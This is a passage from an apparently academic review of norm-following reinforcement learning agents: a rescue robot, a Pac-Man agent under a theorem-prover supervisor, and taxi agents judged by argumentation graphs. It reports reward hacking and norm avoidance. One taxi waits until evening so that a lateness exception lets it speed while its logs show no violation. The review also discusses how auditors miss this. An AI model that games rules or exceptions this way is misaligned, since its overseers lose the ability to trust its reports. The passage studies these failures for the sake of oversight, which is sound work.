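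The sum explains why this agent waits a step for the bridge to clear. Pushing someone lowers the sum by 3.45. Waiting one step multiplies the later rewards by 0.9, which lowers the sum by at most a tenth of the rescue reward and a tenth of the delivery reward, or less than 0.45 in total. Waiting is better as long as the swimmer survives the extra step, and in training there was enough time.

Someone watching the agent wait wouldn't know any of this. The network assigns a value to each action, but it contains no rule that an overseer could read and no record of whether the agent waited because pushing is wrong or because there happened to be time. The overseer would have to run a test to find out whether the agent would still wait if people drowned within three steps.

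The good results also depended on the map. When Dargasz moved the tile where people fall in, a reward-trained agent that had rescued someone in all 877 cases earned only 61 rescue rewards in 791 episodes with someone in the water. When she moved the person on the blocked bridge, another reward-trained agent pushed someone 195 times and completed only 477 deliveries. The robot with the reasoner failed these tests too, but Dargasz could repair it by replacing one or two networks, while each reward-trained agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a nine-by-nine map with three bridges, the search for that weight exceeded her two-hour limit.

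The robot pushed because its judge had taught it to put an immediate rescue first. A different judge could have taught it something else, so the comparison doesn't show that explicit reasoning makes an agent push people.

### Whether returns are the wrong measure

Dargasz argues that this kind of comparison measures the wrong thing, because scoring an agent by its returns assumes that the right action is the one with the best expected outcome. She designed the robot to avoid committing to that view. On her account, an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. Dargasz considers it sound to put the rescue first given that the judge didn't know how long a swimmer would last or how likely a collision was to push someone in. On this view, a robot that follows that priority acts justifiably whether it completes 761 rescues or 413.

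Part of this reply is convincing. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) distinguish between whether an action is right, how good it is, whether it is a justified response to the situation, and which reasons count for and against it. For example, a rescuer who acts sensibly on what they know can arrive too late, and we wouldn't normally call the attempt unjustified. Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that a reward is a single number, while reasons come in different kinds that we can't always add up.

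But Dargasz reports deliveries, pushes and rescues separately, so the figures that count against the robot are not sums of that kind. The number of pushes shows how often the robot did what C forbids, and one can object to those pushes without believing that only consequences matter. The number of rescues likewise reflects how well the robot fulfilled R, the duty to get people out of the water. Dargasz herself uses these counts as evidence that the networks carry out their duties.

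Counting violations and completed tasks separately can also reveal differences between designs that follow a rule equally well. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, ran simulated rescue vehicles through 1,000 scenarios. In each, a user assigned the vehicle one victim, four others needed help, and driving into a hazard zone violated a norm. They recorded whether the vehicle completed the assigned rescue, how many people it saved, how often it violated the norm and how long it took. Three of their designs never entered a hazard zone, and two of those made detours to rescue other victims. When hazards caused no delay, one of the two completed its assigned rescue in about 51 percent of scenarios. The other, which made detours only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time, did so in about 81 percent.

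The judge's ignorance is also a weaker defence than it may seem. Not knowing how long the swimmer will last is a reason to hurry, but the judge also has a reason to hold back if it's unclear how dangerous a collision is. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, which would favour waiting. Dargasz discusses this doctrine when she classifies duties and notes that philosophers disagree about it, but doesn't use it to test the robot's priority.

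Jahn and colleagues describe inferences from reasons as explicit justifications that highlight which considerations the agent weighed. The robot's graph shows these considerations, and the chance of drowning was not among them. In the terms of Baum and colleagues, the graph can show that a push was justified by the reasons the robot had, but not that it was justifiable given all the reasons there were.

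Dargasz does give returns a smaller role. Bad results might lead the judge to reconsider the priority and teach the robot a better one. This seems right, but it requires the judge to see the results. Dargasz has reservations about showing the judge results from a simulation, because they would reveal drowning times that the judge isn't supposed to know. She accepts that real-world statistics should inform the judge.

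### A reward for every rescue

Dargasz could have rewarded the rescue network for each person it pulled out of the water, but she expects that it would then have learned to push people in so that it could rescue them. This would have been reward hacking, in which an agent collects rewards in a way that defeats their purpose.

The reasoner would not have prevented the robot from pushing someone into the water. Suppose one person is in the water to the robot's left and another is standing on the bridge, just below the robot on the map. Moving left is the quickest way to the swimmer and endangers nobody, but the network ranks moving down first because a second person in the water means a second reward. The reasoner checks only the network's first choice, so it finds a conflict and the robot pushes the person in. The reasoner's graph shows B, D and R in red and C in blue, as in a real dilemma,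 and anyone who recomputed the logic would find no error. To catch the problem, the overseer would have to notice on the map that the robot could have gone left.

Dargasz avoided this by giving the network a single reward, when nobody was left in the water. Pushing someone in only delays that reward. However, her formula as printed would also give the reward when the last swimmer drowns, because the simulation then removes that person from the map. Her description mentions only rescues, and the program apparently follows the description, since the robot did not receive hundreds of possible rewards in the tests with chance added.

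Dargasz suggests two alternatives to writing rewards by hand. The network could learn its reward from the judge's feedback, which would also help with the mismatches over the bridge and the order of rescues. Or engineers could state each duty as a formula about what must happen over time and derive the reward from that formula. This would probably make reward hacking less likely. The network might also find better strategies than the judge had in mind, but the judge might not recognise them as fulfilling the duty. She proposes starting with formulas and then refining them through feedback.

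### Open problems of evaluation

One of three problems Dargasz leaves unsolved is finding criteria for judging such an agent that go beyond expected returns. She mentions the Ethical Turing Test, in which human observers assess whether an agent's decisions are ethically adequate. If the observers could also see the agent's reasoning, they could judge whether its rules suit the situation and whether it follows them. They would still need to check the networks separately, because the robot often failed to rescue someone, or pushed someone, even when its graph was correct.

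Another problem is building tools that keep the reasoning readable as it becomes more complex. In one modest extension that Dargasz gives as an example, the robot distinguishes people from animals and has three rescue rules instead of one. One rule covers living beings in general, one covers people and one covers animals, with an order of priority among them.

The last problem is who should have authority to act as the moral judge, and how they should decide what feedback to give. Dargasz doesn't think just any person or group should be able to impose their convictions on the robot, and she worries that relying on public opinion would make popularity the only standard. She points to research on voting and public deliberation as a possible direction, and also suggests involving ethicists and giving the robot some widely accepted reasons to start with, but she doesn't settle on a procedure.

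## Pac-Man under a logic-based supervisor

Dargasz's robot learned its rules from a judge. For other agents, engineers write the rules beforehand, and a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules and facts, applies them at every move. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached such a prover to an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man, as part of a component they called a normative supervisor.

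The maze has 20 by 11 cells, 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that wander at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per move and 500 if a ghost catches it. Two larger power pellets make the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man earns 200 points for each scared ghost it eats. Like Dargasz's networks, the policy predicts the future reward of each move, but it uses a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to an object.

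The norm is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Before each move, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the moves that the walls allow. It then blocks forbidden moves, as a shield does, but it computes which moves to block during play, so engineers can change the norms without retraining the policy.

### A ban, an exception and "counts as" rules

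The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion, as in Horty's default logic. O(p) stands for "p is obligatory", and a ban on p is an obligation not to do it, O(¬p). The ban on eating ghosts is a rule without conditions:

vegan: ⇒ O(¬eat ghost)

An exception is written as a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. In one version of the game, Pac-Man may eat ghosts freely once it has eaten one. The defeater's condition is "a ghost has already been eaten", and when this is true, the defeater blocks the ban on eating ghosts. In this logic, that is a strong permission, because a rule expressly lifts the ban. A move is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it.

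But Pac-Man's only actions are North, South, East, West and Stop, and the ban mentions none of them. "Counts as" rules, also called constitutive norms, make the connection. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within range to the north. A ban on eating then becomes a ban on moving:

scared ghost, ghost in north range, O(¬eat ghost) ⇒ O(¬North)

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a longer chain of rules. Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. From these rules, the prover forbids the same moves as a direct ban on eating blue ghosts would. The longer chain lets engineers add to what "benevolent" means without changing the duty.

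To prove an obligation, the prover needs a rule for it whose conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either have unmet conditions or be overridden by a stronger rule. If two equally strong rules contradict each other, the prover derives neither obligation, whereas Dargasz's robot would pick one at random.

### From one game state to a list of moves

Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, with no walls around it. A scared ghost is two cells to the north, at column 2, row 5, and the other ghost is far away.

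1. The supervisor translates the state into facts: Pac-Man is at (2,3), a ghost is at (2,5), and that ghost is scared.
2. It adds rules about range for this position. Moving north would put Pac-Man at (2,4), one step from the ghost, so the ghost is in north range. Every other action leaves at least two steps between them.
3. The prover applies the vegan rule, finds nothing against it, and derives O(¬eat ghost).
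4. All the conditions of the "counts as" rule for North now hold, so the prover derives O(¬North).
5. It finds no applicable rule against South, East, West or Stop, so the supervisor passes these four to the policy.
6. The policy takes whichever of the four has the highest predicted score.

The range rules are deliberately cautious and forbid any move that could lead to eating a ghost. They rule out North here even though the ghost might have moved away unharmed. In the version with the exception, if Pac-Man had already eaten a ghost, step 3 would fail, so step 4 would also fail and North would return to the list.

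### When every move breaks the norm

Sometimes no move complies, for example when Pac-Man is in a passage with a scared ghost on either side. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. It takes each possible action in turn, adds an obligation to perform that action to the facts, and runs the prover again. The prover's log shows which rules applied and which lost out, and the action's score is:

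score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor forwards the highest-scoring action, or all of them if several tie, and saves a report of the game state. The score treats all rules as equally important, so it cannot represent breaking one rule as worse than breaking another.

Engineers can also write norms for these situations. A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when the agent violates another obligation. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. They tried it on a position from an earlier violation report, with one ghost directly east and another around a corner to the northwest. The supervisor now recommended only Stop, because moving east or west would have broken both norms.

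### Scores and violations

Neufeld and colleagues tested two policies, each trained on 250 games. The "hungry" policy had learned to chase scared ghosts for points. The "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts, because its training did not distinguish scared ones from dangerous ones. Vegetarian Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten (blue / orange) |
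|---|---|---|---|---|
| no supervisor | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 7 / 60 |
| no supervisor | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 / 870 |
| vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 5 / 15 |
| vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 / 20 |
| vegetarian | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 790 |
| vegan, power pellets off limits | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |

With the hungry policy, the vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly changed the win rate. Most of the drop in score came from losing the points for those ghosts. The safe policy ate few ghosts even without a supervisor, so most of its good behaviour under the vegan norm came from training.

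Pac-Man ate most of the remaining 43 ghosts because it was trapped. Neufeld and colleagues prove that vegan Pac-Man runs out of permitted moves only when it is between two ghosts in a place with two exits, or in a dead end with a ghost at the only exit. Their first test of the hungry policy, in 2021, found no violations, but it ran for only 100 games.

A different problem appeared in an early batch of 100 vegetarian games, when Pac-Man ate a blue ghost although permitted moves were available. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same time. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the ban did not apply, but the game made it scared before determining who ate whom. The prover's conclusion followed from the facts it was given. Neufeld and colleagues added rules that keep Pac-Man away from power pellets when a ghost is near, and the violations stopped.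 In the later 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts under a better-trained policy, even without these rules.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when a policy has not learned to work around a ban. Pac-Man doesn't need the power pellets to win, but banning moves onto their cells created more dead ends. The policy kept recommending those moves, and when the supervisor blocked one, the next best move was sometimes Stop. Pac-Man could then stay in place until a ghost caught it. Dargasz's robot got stuck at the blocked bridge for the same reason.

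A policy can also lead Pac-Man more often into situations where it cannot avoid eating a ghost. In the version that lifts the ban after the first ghost is eaten, Pac-Man broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the points from the additional ghosts taught the policy to enter such situations. The evidence for this is weak, since Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in the ordinary vegan game and the difference between 43 and 55 could be chance. But the worry is reasonable. Each report would correctly record that Pac-Man had no permitted move, and an auditor would have to compare many games to notice that the policy was making this happen more often.

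### The same norm written twice

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor using answer set programming, in which a solver looks for consistent sets of conclusions called answer sets. Each norm is a weak constraint, which the solver may break, though doing so adds a penalty. Constraints have levels as well as weights, and the solver satisfies the higher levels first. Engineers can therefore rank the norms, which the original lesser-evil score didn't allow.

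Hatschka and colleagues trained the policy on 250 games and tested it on 1,000, using the original program's connection to the game. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man won 91.2 percent of games, scored 1,217 on average and ate 31 ghosts. With the original supervisor, it won 90.7 percent, scored 1,210 on average and ate 43 ghosts. The new supervisor was also faster, with an average running time of 6.7 seconds compared with 10.1 for the original.

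Under the vegetarian norm, the new version won 90.6 percent of games with an average score of 1,366, slightly better than the original's 89.3 percent and 1,344 in its 1,000-game test. Hatschka and colleagues instead compare it with 94 percent and 1,414, which match the original's early batch of 100 games. They suggest that their Pac-Man would rather lose a game than eat a ghost, but the 1,000-game results give no drop to explain.

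These differences are too small to show that either encoding is better. The policies were trained separately and the ghosts move at random, so the difference between 31 and 43 ghosts could easily be luck. Still, "do not eat ghosts" leaves engineers a lot to decide, including how close a ghost must be before a move counts as eating it, and what to do when every move counts as eating one. Two supervisors could each follow their own rules perfectly and still permit different moves in the same position. Running both on the same recorded positions and comparing the moves they permit would show such differences much better than game totals.

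Ranking the norms had a clearer effect. In a "weak vegan" version, Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The ban on eating the blue ghost has the highest priority. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, compared with 13 and 18 under the ordinary vegan norm.

### Training on the supervisor's verdicts

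A supervisor that only blocks moves teaches the policy nothing about which routes lead to trouble. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out that a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back. In norm-guided reinforcement learning, his remedy, the prover's verdict becomes a second reward during training:

norm reward = −1 if the prover derives a ban on the chosen action, otherwise 0

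The agent learns one prediction for the game score and another for the norm reward. It can add the two, with a weight on the norm prediction, or it can keep only the actions with the best norm prediction and choose the one with the highest predicted score. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best, because doubling it doubles every norm prediction and leaves their order unchanged. If the agent adds the predictions, though, the weight must still be large enough for the norm prediction to outweigh the points for eating ghosts.

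Neufeld tested this with the benevolence norms, first on a board of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, where the agents trained for 9,000 games. The second test used a larger maze with two ghosts, and the agents trained for 300 games. Each row again covers 1,000 test games. The rows for agents trained on verdicts use the weighted sum.

| Maze | Trained on verdicts | Live supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
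|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| small | yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| small | no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| small | yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| large | no | no | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| large | yes | no | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| large | no | yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| large | yes | yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

On the small board, the supervisor alone prevented every violation but greatly reduced the performance of a policy that had learned to hunt the ghost. Training alone produced a better player, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the two won the most games, and the only violation was another collision on a power pellet. In the large maze, the combination again ate the fewest ghosts, but the differences between the last three rows are small.

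On the small board, the method that puts the norm strictly first gave the same results as the weighted sum. In the large maze, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position because it could not break the norm there, so an auditor checking only for violations would have found nothing wrong.

Neufeld also tested whether the agents' behaviour changed when the rules did. He added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and trained the agents again. On the small board, they went back to eating it exactly as often as an agent with no norms. In the large maze, the agent trained on verdicts still avoided both ghosts. Its features included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour, so it couldn't learn a rule about blue ones. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

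A penalty that is the same for every violation can't teach an agent to choose the lesser evil, so *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) counts how many violations each action causes. It also describes a filter that stores verdicts so that the prover doesn't have to run at every step. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique from safety research to train agents by minimising penalties for violations. Neufeld's dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), calls live checking and norm-guided learning "effective, albeit flawed" and recommends using them together.

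### What an auditor can read

The prover logs every rule as applicable, discarded because its conditions did not hold, or defeated by another rule. In the worked example, an auditor can trace the ban on North to the scared ghost, the range rule and the vegan norm, and rerun the proof to check it. If the encoding is too strict or too lax, the auditor can identify the "counts as" rule that causes the problem. The log also distinguishes a move that an exception expressly permits from one that no rule forbids.

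It doesn't explain why Pac-Man then went south and not east. The four remaining actions are equally good under the norms, and the policy chooses between them using its score predictions. Since these predictions are weighted sums, an auditor with the weights and feature values could at least see which features favoured South. As with the courier, the auditor would also need a record of the move the policy would have made without the supervisor.

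*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) makes the supervisor's reasoning easier to read by explaining why it allowed one action and not another. In the paper's example, a taxi passenger wants to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi goes west, towards a shelter. Going west, east or north would break the same number of norms, so the program compares the values behind those norms. Going west violates the duty to the passenger, while the other two violate safety, which ranks higher. The explanation lists the facts, the norms that each action breaks and the ranking of the values.

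Here the explanation fully covers the taxi's choice, because west is the only action left. When several actions remain, the explanation again doesn't cover why the policy prefers one of them. An agent trained on verdicts is also harder to explain, because it can learn to break a norm now to avoid more violations later. It acts this way because of the violations it has learned to expect, and Neufeld and van Berkel leave explaining such actions to future work.

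## Taxi agents that learn to avoid triggering a norm

An agent trained on verdicts learns to avoid being found in violation, which may not serve the norm's purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trained simulated taxis with a program called the judge, which checks after each step whether the taxi has violated a norm. One taxi learned to delay collecting its passenger until evening, when an exception for late taxis let it exceed the speed limit. The judge correctly recorded no violations under its rules.

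### Arguments that attack one another

The judge uses argumentation graphs, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Each node is an argument, and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. The norm is one of the arguments.

Take a ban on stopping on the road. Taxis may stop briefly to let customers in and out, so "the vehicle is a taxi" attacks the ban. A taxi with parking nearby should use it, so "parking spot near" attacks the exception:

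parking spot near → vehicle is a taxi → no stopping on the road

The judge first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It rejects whatever those arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and repeats this until nothing changes. The accepted arguments are called the grounded extension. If there is no parking nearby, nothing attacks the taxi argument, and it defeats the ban. If there is parking, the parking argument defeats the taxi argument, which restores the ban. The judge resolves these conflicts using the direction of the arrows between arguments, rather than by ranking the rules as in Horty's logic.

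### From a stopped taxi to a verdict

Several parties may have views on when a norm applies. Alcaraz calls them stakeholders and models each one as an avatar, which has rules for turning facts into arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. His worked example has one avatar for the taxi company and one for law enforcement. Its two norms are a ban on speeding and the ban on stopping on the road.

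Suppose a taxi is standing still on a city road at 16:23. It is in service, there is hardly any traffic, and a car park less than 40 metres away has plenty of free spaces.

1. The judge translates the state into facts, such as "stopped", "on road", "in city" and "no traffic".
2. The company's avatar derives the arguments "the vehicle is a taxi" and "no traffic". It also has an argument for taxis that are off duty, but that doesn't arise here.
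3. The law-enforcement avatar derives "parking spot near" and "no exception in cities".
4. The judge pools the arguments and attacks from both avatars into one graph for each norm.
5. In the speeding graph, "no traffic" attacks the ban, but "no exception in cities" defeats "no traffic". The ban stands. The taxi isn't moving, so it complies, and the verdict is 0.
6. In the stopping graph, "parking spot near" defeats "the vehicle is a taxi". The ban stands and the taxi has stopped, so the verdict is −1.

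Pooling the arguments lets one party's argument counter another's, which a vote among separate verdicts would not allow. When two arguments attack each other and leave the status of the norm undecided, the judge consults a ranking of the stakeholders and removes the attack from the lower-ranked side. If the status is still undecided, the judge treats the norm as not applying, which gives the agent the benefit of the doubt.

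An overseer who sees only a verdict of 0 therefore can't tell whether the taxi complied, the norm's condition didn't hold, an exception defeated the norm, or the arguments ended in a deadlock.

### Learning the arguments from data

Someone has to write all these arguments, and a taxi's customers may not have the time or expertise. Alcaraz's answer is an algorithm called ARIA, which builds a graph from records of past decisions. *An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* (Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc, 2025) introduced it as a way to understand agents that are already in use and whose workings are hidden. ARIA finds exceptions to a norm but must be given the norm itself. Other methods look for the norms. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of these methods and found gaps in how well they scale, adapt and work in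 practice.

In an ARIA graph, one node represents the decision and the others represent possible facts. The search starts with the decision alone and changes one attack at a time. It prefers graphs that make fewer wrong predictions and, among equally accurate graphs, those with fewer attacks. To predict a new case, the program removes the nodes whose facts are false in that case and checks whether the decision node is accepted.

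Alcaraz tested ARIA on six public datasets, which cover congressional votes, medical diagnoses, irises and wines. It averaged 91.5 percent accuracy, and two variants with richer graphs did about as well. A support vector machine, a standard classifier whose results are harder to interpret, averaged 89.5 percent on the same datasets. ARIA's lead comes from one heart-disease dataset, where it scored 79.3 percent against 57.8. On the other five, the support vector machine averaged about 2 points more. None of the six datasets is about exceptions to norms, and the taxis used handwritten graphs.

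To assess the explanations, Alcaraz used 200 choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare. He trained one graph with only attack arrows and another with support arrows as well. Both predicted 98.4 percent of the test cases correctly. In one scenario, the car can spare two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, and both graphs lead to sparing the two. The attack-only graph's explanation lists two reasons, that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way. The other graph's explanation lists only the legal crossing, because nothing in that graph can override it.

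Alcaraz finds the explanations meaningful, but notes that the method doesn't distinguish between supporting an argument and defeating its attackers. He examined only two scenarios and calls for a deeper study of how easy the graphs are to understand. The scenario also shows that an explanation can predict choices accurately without being faithful. Two graphs that predict equally well give different reasons for the same choice, so at least one of them misdescribes why people made it.

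### How the verdicts enter training

The judge scores the state the taxi reaches, whereas the Pac-Man supervisor checked moves before the agent made them. The taxi learns from these scores using the version of Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning that gives the norms strict priority over reward.

Suppose a customer is waiting beside a city road with a limit of 50 km/h, and there is parking nearby.

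| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. Alcaraz also built a more tolerant version, which keeps any action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest.

After training, the taxi no longer needs the judge, so the operator can remove the avatars from the vehicle to protect the stakeholders' private information. After an accident, investigators can reconnect the avatars and work out which norms applied at that moment. They can then learn whether the taxi's action was allowed, but not why the taxi took it, because no reasoner was running when the policy chose the action.

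### Four versions of the taxi game

The taxis drive on a ten-by-ten grid for up to 60 steps. A taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger and loses 1 point per step at slow speed or half a point per step at fast speed. One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot, and the taxi loses 5 points for collecting the one at the parking spot. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Each taxi trained for 2 million steps, and Alcaraz then watched it follow its learned policy.

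| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | basic game | 77 points out of a possible 79, no violations |
| B | no cost for time before the pickup; extra points for the pickup | 140.5 points, the maximum, with no violations |
| C | the speeding ban sometimes applies despite an exception | the taxi complied, including when the exception was switched off |
| D | a pavement tile offers a shortcut | the strict taxi kept off it; the tolerant taxi took it, for more reward and one violation |

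Taxis are off duty in the morning and may not stop on the road then. In version A, the taxi lost 2 points because it couldn't predict exactly when morning would end and stepped back instead of picking up its passenger. It was apparently waiting for its working hours to begin.

The shortcut in version D breaks a norm, but the violation appears in the count. Designers may even want an agent to make such choices. *Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli) uses two settings, reluctance and prudence, to move an agent between strict compliance and weighing a norm against the results.

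Version B produced the unrecorded behaviour. A taxi with a passenger on board in the evening counts as late, and being late overrides the speeding ban. The argument that allows no exceptions in cities evidently doesn't apply on this map. Waiting for the passenger carried no penalty, so the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast. The scores imply nine fast moves with the passenger on board, with 45 points for the pickup and 100 for the delivery, minus 4.5 for the moves, for a total of 140.5. The same moves at slow speed would have brought 136 points, so the taxi gained at most 4.5 points by getting around the speed limit.

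A taxi can make itself late by waiting even under the worked example's less crude definition of "late", which is that the taxi cannot reach the destination by the promised time. Alcaraz doubts that more careful drafting would solve the problem, since conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computer science.

### A definition of norm avoidance

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes norm avoidance as following a norm's formal rules while using loopholes to get around its purpose. The thesis makes this precise by distinguishing non-compliance from violation. An agent fails to comply whenever it does what the norm forbids, but it commits a violation only if no exception has defeated the norm at the time. For example, a taxi that speeds because it is late fails to comply but commits no violation, because being late is an exception to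 the norm against speeding.

Such a step counts as norm avoidance unless it has one of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm itself, but on a fully compliant path to a goal that it could not have reached compliantly without defeating the norm.

The printed definition requires both excuses, but one is about outside causes and the other is about the agent's own actions. In the thesis's test cases, either one is enough. The taxi in version B has neither, because it could have driven slowly the whole way and its waiting served no other task.

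Norm avoidance differs from reward hacking, which the delivery robot's designer feared if she rewarded it for every rescue. The reward may be sensible, and the agent exploits the exception to the norm instead. Alcaraz gives another example, in which Pac-Man is banned from eating ghosts but may eat an orange ghost right beside it to protect itself. Pac-Man then has an incentive to go and stand next to orange ghosts.

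### Three remedies and six tests

To discourage avoidance, the agent has to track who caused the exception. Alcaraz also trains it to predict whether a norm will be defeated. The agent is responsible for a defeat if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. It remembers that responsibility for the rest of the run, so it can count a later failure to comply against itself even when the judge reports no violation.

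The three remedies all put avoiding violations first, and differ in what comes next:

- **Lex** minimises non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two priorities before reward. The agent should reach as many goals as possible, and it should comply with norms even when something else has defeated them.
- **Lex-O** has the same order as Lex-C, but excuses the agent for defeating a norm on a compliant path to a genuine goal.

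Alcaraz tried them on six small scenarios. In the energy scenarios, an agent may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than it needs from a shared pool.

| Scenario | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle blocks the road, no detour | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Obstacle blocks the road, longer detour exists | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
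| Agent could use too little shared energy so that it may buy and store more | use the normal amount | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent uses less in order to share with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| Tram could wait for extra passengers, then speed because it is late | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tram waits at a very busy stop | wait, then shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

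Lex fails at the detour because the obstacle defeated the norm, so the agent isn't responsible and takes the quicker route over the pavement. Lex and Lex-C both fail when the agent shares energy, because they penalize it for doing so.

The reward-only agent is a weak comparison, since it ignores norms and violates them in three scenarios. The taxis' method would be a better comparison. Judging by the descriptions, it would probably pass the first and fourth scenarios and fail the rest. Lex-O's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Alcaraz built the scenarios around the same questions as his definition. In all six scenarios, the outcome of each action is certain. He did not run the remedies on the taxi game.

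The remedies also have drawbacks. The agent must learn to make several more predictions, and it can learn to predict its own responsibility only after it has learned to predict compliance and defeat. Lex-C and Lex-O also need designers to mark which states count as goals. The agent gives up some reward, and in the third scenario it doesn't achieve its objective at all. Alcaraz acknowledges that no existing method guarantees that an agent won't avoid norms.

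### When using an exception is legitimate

Many people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Alcaraz sees nothing wrong with walking a dog that someone already had or wanted anyway. He also thinks people have a right to adopt a dog just to get outside. He argues that artificial agents have no such rights and should behave ideally, not just permissibly.

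This standard is too strict for exceptions meant to encourage their use. Suppose a city bans cars from its bus lanes but exempts electric taxis because it wants companies to buy them. A dispatch program that sends an electric taxi in order to use the bus lane does what the city hoped. The definition still counts this as avoiding the norm, since the program could have sent a petrol taxi by the ordinary road. Distinguishing this case from waiting until evening requires knowing the exception's purpose, which the graph does not represent.

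Whether behaviour counts as avoidance also depends on which goals the designers list. The agent in the fourth scenario may use less energy and then buy more if sharing with neighbours is a goal, but the same behaviour is avoidance if it isn't. Alcaraz recognises that people may disagree about this scenario and suggests Lex-C for those who do.

An exception might cancel a norm or only outweigh it. When the delivery robot pushed someone off the bridge during a rescue, the person's presence still counted against pushing. If the speeding ban works the same way, a late taxi still has a reason to drive slowly and should speed as little as possible. Alcaraz doubts that an agent can easily work out which kind of exception it faces without more expert knowledge.

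### What the record needs to show

A log of the taxi's trip in version B might look like this:

| Step | Time of day | Passenger | Speed | Speeding ban | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | morning | not collected | slow | applies | no violation |
| 12 | day | not collected | slow | applies | no violation |
| 16 | evening | on board | fast | defeated: late | no violation |
| 17 | evening | on board | fast | defeated: late | no violation |

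Every entry is correct. The normative narrator of Neufeld and van Berkel explains one action in one state, so at step 16 it could only show that the taxi was late and therefore allowed to speed. Investigators who reconnect the avatars for that moment would get the same answer. The important behavior occurred around step 12, when the taxi could have been collecting its passenger.

To make this visible, the log should record failures to comply even when an exception excuses them, along with the argument that defeated the norm and the step at which that argument became true. The overseer can then check what the agent was doing before that step. The log should also record the agent's goal, the other actions available at the time, and the agent's predictions of whether each would defeat the norm. These predictions are learned and may be wrong, so the overseer would need to check some by replaying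 the trip.

Comparing many trips would also help. Traffic can explain some late arrivals, but a taxi that is late on every trip, even when the roads are clear, is probably causing the delay.

A more direct test may be possible in Version C, where an operator can tell the taxi that the speeding ban will apply regardless of any exceptions. If the taxi has trained with orders that last a whole trip, the overseer can give such an order in the morning. A taxi that had been waiting only to speed should then collect its passenger straight away.

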